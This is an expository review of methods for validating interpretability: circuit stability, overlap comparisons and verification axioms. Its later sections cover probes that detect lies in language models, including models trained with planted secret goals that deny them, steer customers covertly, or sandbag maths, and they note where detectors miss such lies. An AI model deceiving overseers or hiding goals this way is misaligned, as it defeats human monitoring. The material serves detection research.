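In practice, researchers usually report one circuit from one run of one method. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, repeated the search under many conditions in GPT-2 Small and two versions of Llama 3.2 1B. They measured how similar two circuits are by the Jaccard index:

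Jaccard index = number of edges in both circuits / number of edges in either circuit

Some of the variation comes from the model itself. In GPT-2 Small, the standard deviation of an edge's exact effect across inputs was often about half the mean. With edge attribution patching, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean. When the researchers drew 100 new samples from the same data and searched for a circuit with each one, the average Jaccard index between the circuits was 0.56. Rewording the prompts changed the circuits less, with an index of 0.80.

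The choice of method mattered too. The table shows circuits from the instruction-tuned Llama for a task in which the model must name a later year than the one in the prompt. The reference circuit comes from attribution patching with integrated gradients over inputs, summed scores, and edges replaced by their averages. Error is the share of inputs on which the circuit and the full model disagree. The last column follows from the published sizes and Jaccard indices:

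| Change from the reference | Error | Edges | Jaccard index | Edges shared with the reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.19 | 28 | 1 | 28 |
| edges replaced with values from an altered input | 0.20 | 16 | 0.571 | 16 |
| the same, with median scores | 0.20 | 10 | 0.086 | 3 |
| altered input, gradients over activations | 0.20 | 17 | 0.098 | 4 |
| averages taken separately at each position | 0.41 | 33 | 0.298 | 14 |

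The index of 0.571 in the second row overstates the disagreement, because the reference contains every edge of the smaller circuit. The third and fourth rows are real disagreements. Those circuits share only three or four edges with the reference but have almost the same error. An empty circuit would be a useful comparison, because such similar errors from such different edges might mean that the circuits all fall back on the same default answers.

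On the study's other two tasks, every circuit from this model gave a different output from the model on at least 69% of inputs. Because these circuits fail so often, the differences among them are evidence that the search is unreliable, not that there are several good explanations. The paper distinguishes unstable estimates, which better methods or more data might fix, from explanations that no amount of data could tell apart.

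Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if the average Jaccard index stays above 0.8 over at least 100 resamples. Small circuits could hardly meet that standard. Two six-edge circuits that share five edges have an index of 5/7, or 0.71. Two circuits of equal size that differ in one edge need at least nine edges each to reach 0.8.

### Ties, baselines and a 67% overlap

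Even when the circuits are fixed, comparing them differently can change the conclusion. In *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, Sheng and Fu (2026) trained transformers to predict the next step of short proofs in the proof language Lean. The proof rules are fixed and the names are random, so differences between circuits are less likely to come from the wording of the task.

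Sheng and Fu compared a dense model with one in which 75% of the weights are zero. The ten top-ranked attention heads in the two models had a Jaccard index of 0.666, equivalent to sharing eight of the ten. But many heads had equal scores, and the software broke ties in numerical order. When Sheng and Fu broke the ties at random, the index fell to 0.028.

For example, if all 1,024 heads in both models had the same score, breaking ties in numerical order would select heads 1 to 10 both times. The overlap would be perfect even though the scores contained no information about which heads matter.

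Comparing overlap with a random baseline is equally important. Groups of connections in the two models had an overlap index of 0.163, compared with 0.155 for groups drawn at random in proportion to their scores. Repeated searches on a single model gave 0.78 to 0.80. In the sparse model, random selections of the same size gave 0.75 to 0.77, so the high overlap there is weak evidence that the search is stable. The rankings of the groups did agree more than expected by chance.

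A circuit can still be useful for prediction when overlap is unclear. In a sparse model also trained with reinforcement learning, Sheng and Fu removed the components that were in the circuit for combining proof rules but in none of the circuits for single rules. Accuracy on combined proofs fell from at least 97.5% to between 29.5% and 94%, depending on the task, while accuracy on single rules stayed above 99%. This supports a claim about what those components do in that model, whether or not another model has the same circuit.

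### Axioms from program analysis

Most circuit tests check only the final output. *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues, 2025) also checks the intermediate steps. It borrows from abstract interpretation, a theory of static analysis in which an analyser computes with simplified values, such as "integer" instead of 4. The paper explains a network with a readable program that has one step for each of the network's parts. One function translates activations into the program's symbols, and another translates them back.

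The explanation must pass four tests at every step, each with an error rate of at most ε:

| Axiom | What must agree |
|---|---|
| prefix equivalence | the network's translated activation and the explanation's value, when both start from the input |
| component equivalence | the same two values, when the explanation's step starts from the network's previous activation |
| prefix replaceability | the network's normal output and its output when the explanation computes everything up to that step |
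| component replaceability | the network's normal output and its output when the explanation computes only that step |

The prefix tests are necessary because small errors can add up. If each of 20 steps independently has a 2% chance of being wrong, at least one will be wrong in about 33% of runs. Researchers can estimate ε by counting failures on test inputs. With no failures in 1,000 inputs, the 95% confidence interval for the error rate runs from 0 to about 0.4%.

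Palumbo and colleagues applied the axioms to a published explanation of a network that does modular addition and to a new explanation of a small transformer that determines whether logical formulas with five variables can be true. By their account, the transformer reads a formula's clauses and then checks different assignments of true and false to the variables. They report evidence that both explanations satisfy the axioms.

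They describe the four axioms as necessary but perhaps not sufficient, and the network with units A and B shows one reason. An explanation that reads the copied value from A and writes it to both units when translating back passes all four tests without error. So does an explanation that reads the value from B. The tests use activations from normal runs or from the explanation's own translations, in which A and B always agree, so they never produce a case where A and B differ, which would distinguish the two explanations.

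### Proofs about circuits

All of these tests sample inputs, so they can miss a rare failure. Formal verification would rule this out by proving that a circuit matches the network on every input in a stated range. The network with A and B is small enough to verify by hand because `x` has only two values. The circuit with only A is correct on both, and removing A would break it, so it is provably faithful and minimal. The same proof works for the circuit with only B.

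A proof also depends on the value given to the removed units. If a researcher sets them to 1 instead of 0, the circuit with only A outputs 1 for every input, which is wrong when `x` is 0. The circuit with only B fails in the same way. Requiring a proof to hold for both replacement values would rule out these two circuits and leave the one with both units.

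## What results on programs show about subjects without labels

Researchers rarely study variable types or bracket depth for their own sake. They hope to use the same methods on properties that no analyser can compute, such as whether a model believes what it tells a user. Results on programs could carry over to such a property in four ways, each with its own premises:

| Result on programs | Example | What must hold for it to carry over |
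|---|---|---|
| a method failed | a flexible alignment map got a perfect score on an untrained network | the cause of the failure is also present in the new case |
| a method has a certain error rate | role probes still accepted about 70% of variables that had lost their role | similar representations, similar shortcuts and, for precision, similar base rates |
| one method beat another | ACDC found known circuits better than plain attribution patching | the weaknesses that separated the two methods matter as much in the new case |
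| a control exposed a false positive | random labels showed how much a probe could memorise | someone can build the control for the new property, and it covers that property's shortcuts |

Control procedures transfer most easily from programs to subjects without labels. A researcher can compare a trained network with random copies regardless of what the labels mean, even if some are wrong.

Error rates are the hardest results to carry over, because each of their three premises can fail separately. A type probe may rely on variable names, while an honesty probe may rely on a hesitant tone or on an instruction to lie in the prompt. The false-positive rate of one is therefore weak evidence of the other's. Even if the false-positive rate stayed the same, precision would fall if lies were rarer than the program fact was.

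The premise of similar representations has some support, at least across models. In *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) fitted linear maps between the residual streams of different models, using only unlabelled prompts. They used these maps to transfer a direction that controls refusal, a correctness direction and a sentiment probe. Across 110 pairs of models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, how much transferred depended on the data used to fit the map. They also proved that a linear map works wherever the two models correspond linearly on the data it covers. But these maps transfer the same property from one model to another, so they can't turn a type probe into a probe for a different property, such as honesty.

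### Does failure on a small model predict failure on a large one?

Gupta and colleagues describe InterpBench as a worst-case analysis. They argue that a method that can't recover accurate circuits there won't give faithful results in the most advanced language models. Each InterpBench network is tiny and runs a single algorithm, whereas a language model handles many subtasks at once. They also concede that results on their networks may not represent larger ones.

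The argument assumes that a small known network is easier in every respect that matters to the method. Some failures carry over to large networks without this assumption. For example, Sutter and colleagues proved that an unrestricted alignment map can fit almost any algorithm, and their proof applies to large networks as well as small ones.

A small network may be harder for a particular method than a larger one, and plain attribution patching is a likely example. It did poorly on the InterpBench networks, whose gradients are very small, but in *MIB* its circuits reproduced GPT-2 Small's behaviour on one task almost as well as any other method's. That result doesn't prove that the method found the right edges.

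Gupta and colleagues left sparse autoencoders (SAEs) out of the InterpBench evaluation because the networks have so few features. If an SAE did badly on such a network, that would be weak evidence of how it performs on a language model.

Artificial training is a likely source of such peculiarities, and benchmark designers can't simply avoid it. They don't know whether a network trained in the ordinary way has learned the intended algorithm, but forcing the algorithm on it may produce a mechanism that ordinary training never would. More realistic training helps, but measuring how much would require ordinary networks with known circuits, which don't exist.

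Tuning makes the problem worse. A developer who tries twenty versions of a circuit finder and keeps the one with the highest AUROC on InterpBench may be selecting for a method suited to tiny gradients and to components outside the circuit that barely affect the output. Developers can't treat the score as a number to maximise, because a higher score is useful only if it predicts accuracy on other networks, whereas a higher score on a programming test at least means that the model solved more problems.

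The worst-case argument is stronger when researchers know why a method failed, because they can look for the same cause in a large model. If the cause was gradient size, for example, they can easily measure it in any network whose weights are available.

### Code correctness, with tests as labels

Whether a program does what its user asked is harder to label than a type but easier than honesty. Researchers can test the program, but tests miss some errors, and no analyser can derive the user's intention from the code.

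Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues (2026), in *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness*, studied how well a single direction in a model's activations can identify correct code. One way to compute it is to subtract the average activation on failing programs from the average on correct ones. To test a direction, they projected four candidate solutions to a task onto it and picked the one with the highest score. Guessing would be right 25% of the time. They tried four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on two benchmarks, HumanEval, which has short self-contained problems, and BigCodeBench, whose tasks call external libraries. The average accuracy depended on where the programs used to compute the direction came from:

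| Source of those programs | BigCodeBench | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|
| the same benchmark | 52% | 50% |
| MBPP+, another set of Python problems | 35% | 43% |
| tasks generated by a language model | 22% | 42% |

These averages include many poor set-ups, and the best ones did much better. But the better way to read the activations differed between the two benchmarks. On BigCodeBench, averaging over the whole program gave 71% to 77% across the four models, while reading only the last token gave 48% to 54%. On HumanEval, reading the last token gave 65% to 75%, while averaging gave 50% to 64%. The ranking reversed even though both benchmarks are sets of Python problems, which are much more alike than code and honesty are.

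Correct and failing programs usually differ in style as well as correctness, so Ribeiro and colleagues also computed a direction from pairs that differ in a single injected fault, such as `a - b` in place of `a + b`. On held-out BigCodeBench pairs, this direction identified the correct program 83.3% of the time, against 50% for guessing. On the benchmark's own candidates, it was right only 19.6% of the time. Choosing the layer using BigCodeBench labels raised this to 32.9%, still far below the 56.7% for comparable directions computed from ordinary BigCodeBench solutions. On HumanEval, the loss was only about 5 points. Ribeiro and colleagues conclude that recognising a damaged copy of a program is different from judging independent attempts.

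A score below 25% also suggests that the direction tends to rank wrong programs above correct ones. A difference in style may explain this. In the ordinary pairs, the correct program is the benchmark's reference solution and a language model wrote the failing one, so a direction could partly separate reference solutions from model-written code. Injected faults remove that difference. However, adding faulty programs that a language model had rewritten hardly changed the result (19.0%), which is some evidence against this explanation.

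### Which features drive the answer

Some causal tests don't need labels. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied Gemma 2 9B under instructions to answer factual questions deceptively. They took an existing truth probe, which separated true from false statements with an AUROC of 0.98, and examined which parts of it affect the model's answers.

They decomposed the activations at one layer into 16,384 SAE features and ranked the features in two ways. The first ranking measured how closely a feature's direction aligns with the probe's. The second measured how sensitive the model's preference for "True" over "False" is to the feature. Only 12 of the top 100 features appeared on both lists. They then removed 16 features at a time and counted how often the answer changed:

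| Features removed | Answers changed | Relative shift in the probe's score |
|---|---|---|
| chosen by alignment and how active they are | 17.6% | 0.40 |
| high on both lists | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| most aligned with the probe | 6.1% | 0.16 |
| random | 0.8% | 0.00 |

The features most aligned with the probe moved the probe's score three times as much as the features on both lists, but changed half as many answers. The title is broader than this result, which shows only that a feature's alignment with the probe is a poor guide to its influence on the model. Removing the probe's whole direction changed 18.1% of answers, so the direction does influence behaviour.

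Removing the features also did not make the model honest. In one run on 800 statements, 86 answers changed from "True" to "False" and 4 changed from "False" to "True", and accuracy fell from 40% to 33%. The study covers one model, mainly at one layer, so the numbers may differ for other models or layers.

Guo, Li and Chen (2026) proved a more general point in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* A small case illustrates it. Suppose an activation consists of two numbers, and the second is 0 in every observed run. A network that outputs the first number and a network that outputs the first plus five times the second would agree on all of these runs. Setting the second number to 1 would leave the first network's output unchanged and raise the second network's output by 5. No correlation or probe score computed from the observed runs can distinguish the two networks.

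Gradients can predict how an intervention will change a network's output because they measure the network's sensitivity directly. When Guo and colleagues set single SAE features to zero in four models, gradients correctly predicted whether the output would rise or fall in 91% to 97% of the cases where it changed, while probes did so in only 17% to 35%. The probes probably scored below one half because they read only the last position, so they predict no change when a feature is active only at earlier positions.

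A researcher can run these tests for any property that should affect a measurable output, but the tests support only some kinds of claim. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) argues that interventions support claims about how an edit changes behaviour over a set of prompts. It also argues that claims about what the model would have done on a particular prompt under an intervention nobody ran are largely unverifiable without controlled supervision.

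### Why honesty has no analyser

To label a statement as a lie, a researcher has to know what the model believes. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue that researchers currently lack examples they can label with enough confidence. They focus on strategic deception, in which a system tries to create a false belief in someone to achieve something.

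Part of the difficulty is that people disagree about what counts as deception. A stick insect misleads predators without intending to, and a dog may whine at the door only because whining has got it into the garden before. A poker player who bluffs acts on a belief about what the opponent will think. A model trained to give wrong answers to anyone named Alice is probably more like the dog, but we can't tell from its output alone. Role-play is just as unclear. In one test, which casts the model as a guard who hides a security breach from the president, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a story scene with stage directions, which the test would count as dishonest.

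Analysers also differ in their definitions, for instance in whether influence through a condition counts as a dependence. But once a researcher has chosen a definition, it settles nearly every case in a short program. Smith and colleagues treat a belief as whatever best predicts a system's behaviour, and acknowledge that several sets of beliefs may predict it equally well. In some cases, then, there may be no further fact for a label to record.

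Edits to subjects without labels are also less precise than edits to programs. Changing `x = 10` to `x = 20` alters one value, and running the program shows the exact effect. A comparable edit for testing honesty would give a model a reason to lie without changing its beliefs. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, expecting it to lie about its identity. Gemini maintained the claim so firmly that they think the prompt had changed its belief, which would make its answer honest.

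Even with perfect labels, a probe might have nothing to find that is common to all lies. Smith and colleagues imagine an extreme case, a model that is only a huge table of stored answers. Some of the answers would be deceptive, but nothing inside the table would mark them. They expect each simpler form of deception in real models to have its own mechanism, so a detector that works on one form may miss another.

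### Models with a planted secret

Researchers can get closer to a known answer by training a model organism, which is a model with a deliberately hidden belief or goal. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) made 13 of these for *Did you lie?* from two versions of the 27-billion-parameter Qwen model. They wrote a prompt describing the hidden belief or goal, collected the model's answers under that prompt, had another model lightly edit them, and trained Qwen to give the edited answers without the prompt.

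One of the models treats every user as a woman. It uses feminine endings when it translates "I went to the bakery" into French, but answers no when the user asks whether it knows their gender. Such translations were part of the evidence that the belief was real. The test questions came from outside the training data, and the newer Qwen version acted on the planted gender in 78% of cases.

The researchers tested three detectors that don't read the model's written reasoning. The Apollo probe learns from true and false facts, and the Did-You-Lie probe reads the activation where the model answers a follow-up question about whether it lied. A third detector uses the model's yes-or-no probabilities on 50 unrelated questions. The table compares lies that a prompt told the model to tell with lies about a planted secret:

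| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted | Balanced accuracy, planted | AUROC, prompted | AUROC, planted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

Neither the detectors' error rates nor their ranking carried over from prompted lies to planted ones, although the same kinds of model told both. The detector with the highest AUROC on prompted lies had the lowest on planted ones. The Apollo probe still ranked planted lies above honest answers 75% of the time, but its decisions were almost worthless, so much of its failure came from the cutoff, which the researchers had set on ordinary conversations. The probes for variable roles failed on edited programs in the same way.

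Cutoffs can also be wrong for simpler reasons. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported catching at least 96% of lies with 1% false positives. When Cooney and colleagues replicated the study, they found a discrepancy in the code that set the cutoff, and correcting it lowered the share of lies caught to 73.2%.

A further check on the cause of the drop used a prompt, instead of training, to give the model its secret about the user's gender. The Did-You-Lie probe then reached a balanced accuracy of 0.85, which suggests that training had made the lies harder for it to detect. The other two detectors were near chance even with the prompted model, so they apparently don't work on this kind of lie.

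Planted beliefs are not ground truth in the way that a compiled variable is, because researchers can confirm that a model holds a belief only by detecting it. They can therefore only use secrets that show up in some setting. Cooney and colleagues kept answers in which the model's written reasoning mentioned the secret. A language model that read this reasoning scored 0.82, partly because the selection favoured cases it could detect.

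Later results are better. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained probes on up to 152,980 labelled transcripts, the strongest of which read several layers and many tokens. They tested seven of the secrets from Cooney and colleagues and one of their own. Each model denied both the goal it had and goals it didn't have, and the probe was used to distinguish the false denials from the true ones. The AUROC was between 0.904 and 0.997 for five of the eight models, and 0.81 and 0.83 for the two with a belief about gender. But the median was 0.908, while comparing the model's probabilities of admitting and denying a lie gave 0.913. On this test, the probes therefore added little to what the model's outputs already contained.

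The eighth model, which deliberately does badly at maths, had an AUROC of only 0.63. Hollinsworth and colleagues argued that the label was the problem, because the model may not believe it has the goal when someone asks. After they put an example of the hidden behaviour in the prompt, the AUROC rose to 0.93. They may well be right, but a disagreement between a probe and an interpreter about a program's output would be much easier to resolve, because anyone could rerun the program.

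Hollinsworth and colleagues' own model steers business customers towards a fictional cloud provider and denies doing so, but behaves normally with free users. The probe flagged 94% of the false denials to business customers, with 2% false positives, but only 2% of the model's denials of the same goal to free users. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model, in its role for free users, in some sense believes it has no such goal. If we instead count the goal as the model's in every role, the unflagged denials are lies that the probe missed, and the experiment doesn't show which description is right.

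Planted secrets may also be unusually easy to find. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compared 33 such models with their originals. The differences in activations revealed the training goal even on seemingly unrelated text, and the paper concludes that the signals are artificially strong. The comparison requires the original model, so it doesn't show that a probe on the finetuned model alone uses the same traces. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) reports that the training method strongly affects how interpretable these models are. An error rate measured on planted secrets therefore depends partly on how they were planted.

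### A protocol from program output to hidden goals

Suppose a researcher has a probe that detects false statements about what a program prints, and wants to use a similar probe on a coding agent that denies having a hidden goal. A useful step in between is a statement such as "All tests passed" when the test log is in the prompt. The table follows the same procedure through all three:

| Step | "This program prints 15" | "All tests passed", with the log | "I have no other goal" |
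|---|---|---|---|
| 1. label the statement | run the program | read the log | no independent source |
| 2. look for shortcuts | random labels, untrained networks, text-only classifiers | the same | the same |
| 3. change one fact | edit a number and rerun | change "0 failed" to "2 failed" | compare models with and without a planted goal |
| 4. set a cutoff | on edited programs | on edited logs | on planted models only |
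| 5. intervene | predict the exact new output | predict a switch from "passed" to "failed" | compare with random directions |

**Step 1** changes meaning even in the first column. An interpreter shows whether the statement is true, but a model that miscalculates may believe a false answer. The researcher should therefore keep only programs that the model gets right under a neutral prompt. For the test log, the researcher can use a rule from Hollinsworth and colleagues, which counts a statement as a knowing falsehood if it contradicts clear evidence in the prompt. They estimate that 0.74% of their labels are wrong, but they based that estimate on another language model's judgement. For the denial, the label depends on what the researcher believes about the model's training, and this step no longer provides a way to check it.

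**Step 2** still applies in full, and the comparison with a text-only classifier becomes a stronger test. Such a classifier could label every statement about the log correctly, because the log contains the answer. But it can't tell whether the denial is a lie if two models write the same words and only one of them is lying. If the probe can, it must be using information in the activations that isn't in the text. The researcher should also compare the probe with the model's own output probabilities, which did as well as the probe on the planted goals.

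Step 3 works almost as well for the log as for a program, since the edit changes one number, and that number determines the correct report. For the denial, the two models being compared differ in many weights, so a probe could be detecting traces of the extra training. Training the second model on a harmless secret of similar size would help rule this out, as would mixing unrelated data into both training sets.

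**Step 4** can be only partly checked. The researcher can hold out whole types of planted secret and measure how far the error rates move, but can't measure the error rates on the model of interest. Even if the best result above carried over, with 94% of lies caught and 2% false positives, the probe's precision would depend on how many denials were lies, which nobody knows for a model without labels. If 100 of 10,000 denials were lies, the probe would flag 94 of them along with 198 honest denials, for a precision of 32%. If only 10 were lies, precision would be about 4%.

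**Step 5** still shows whether the direction affects the model's answers. In the program, copying an activation that carries `x` should produce one particular number, and any other result refutes the claim. There is no equally exact prediction for a hidden goal. If the agent admits to a hidden goal once the direction is removed, it may have stopped lying, or the edit may have made it more likely to say yes. Asking about goals it almost certainly doesn't have would help to distinguish these, because an agent that has only become more agreeable will admit to those too.
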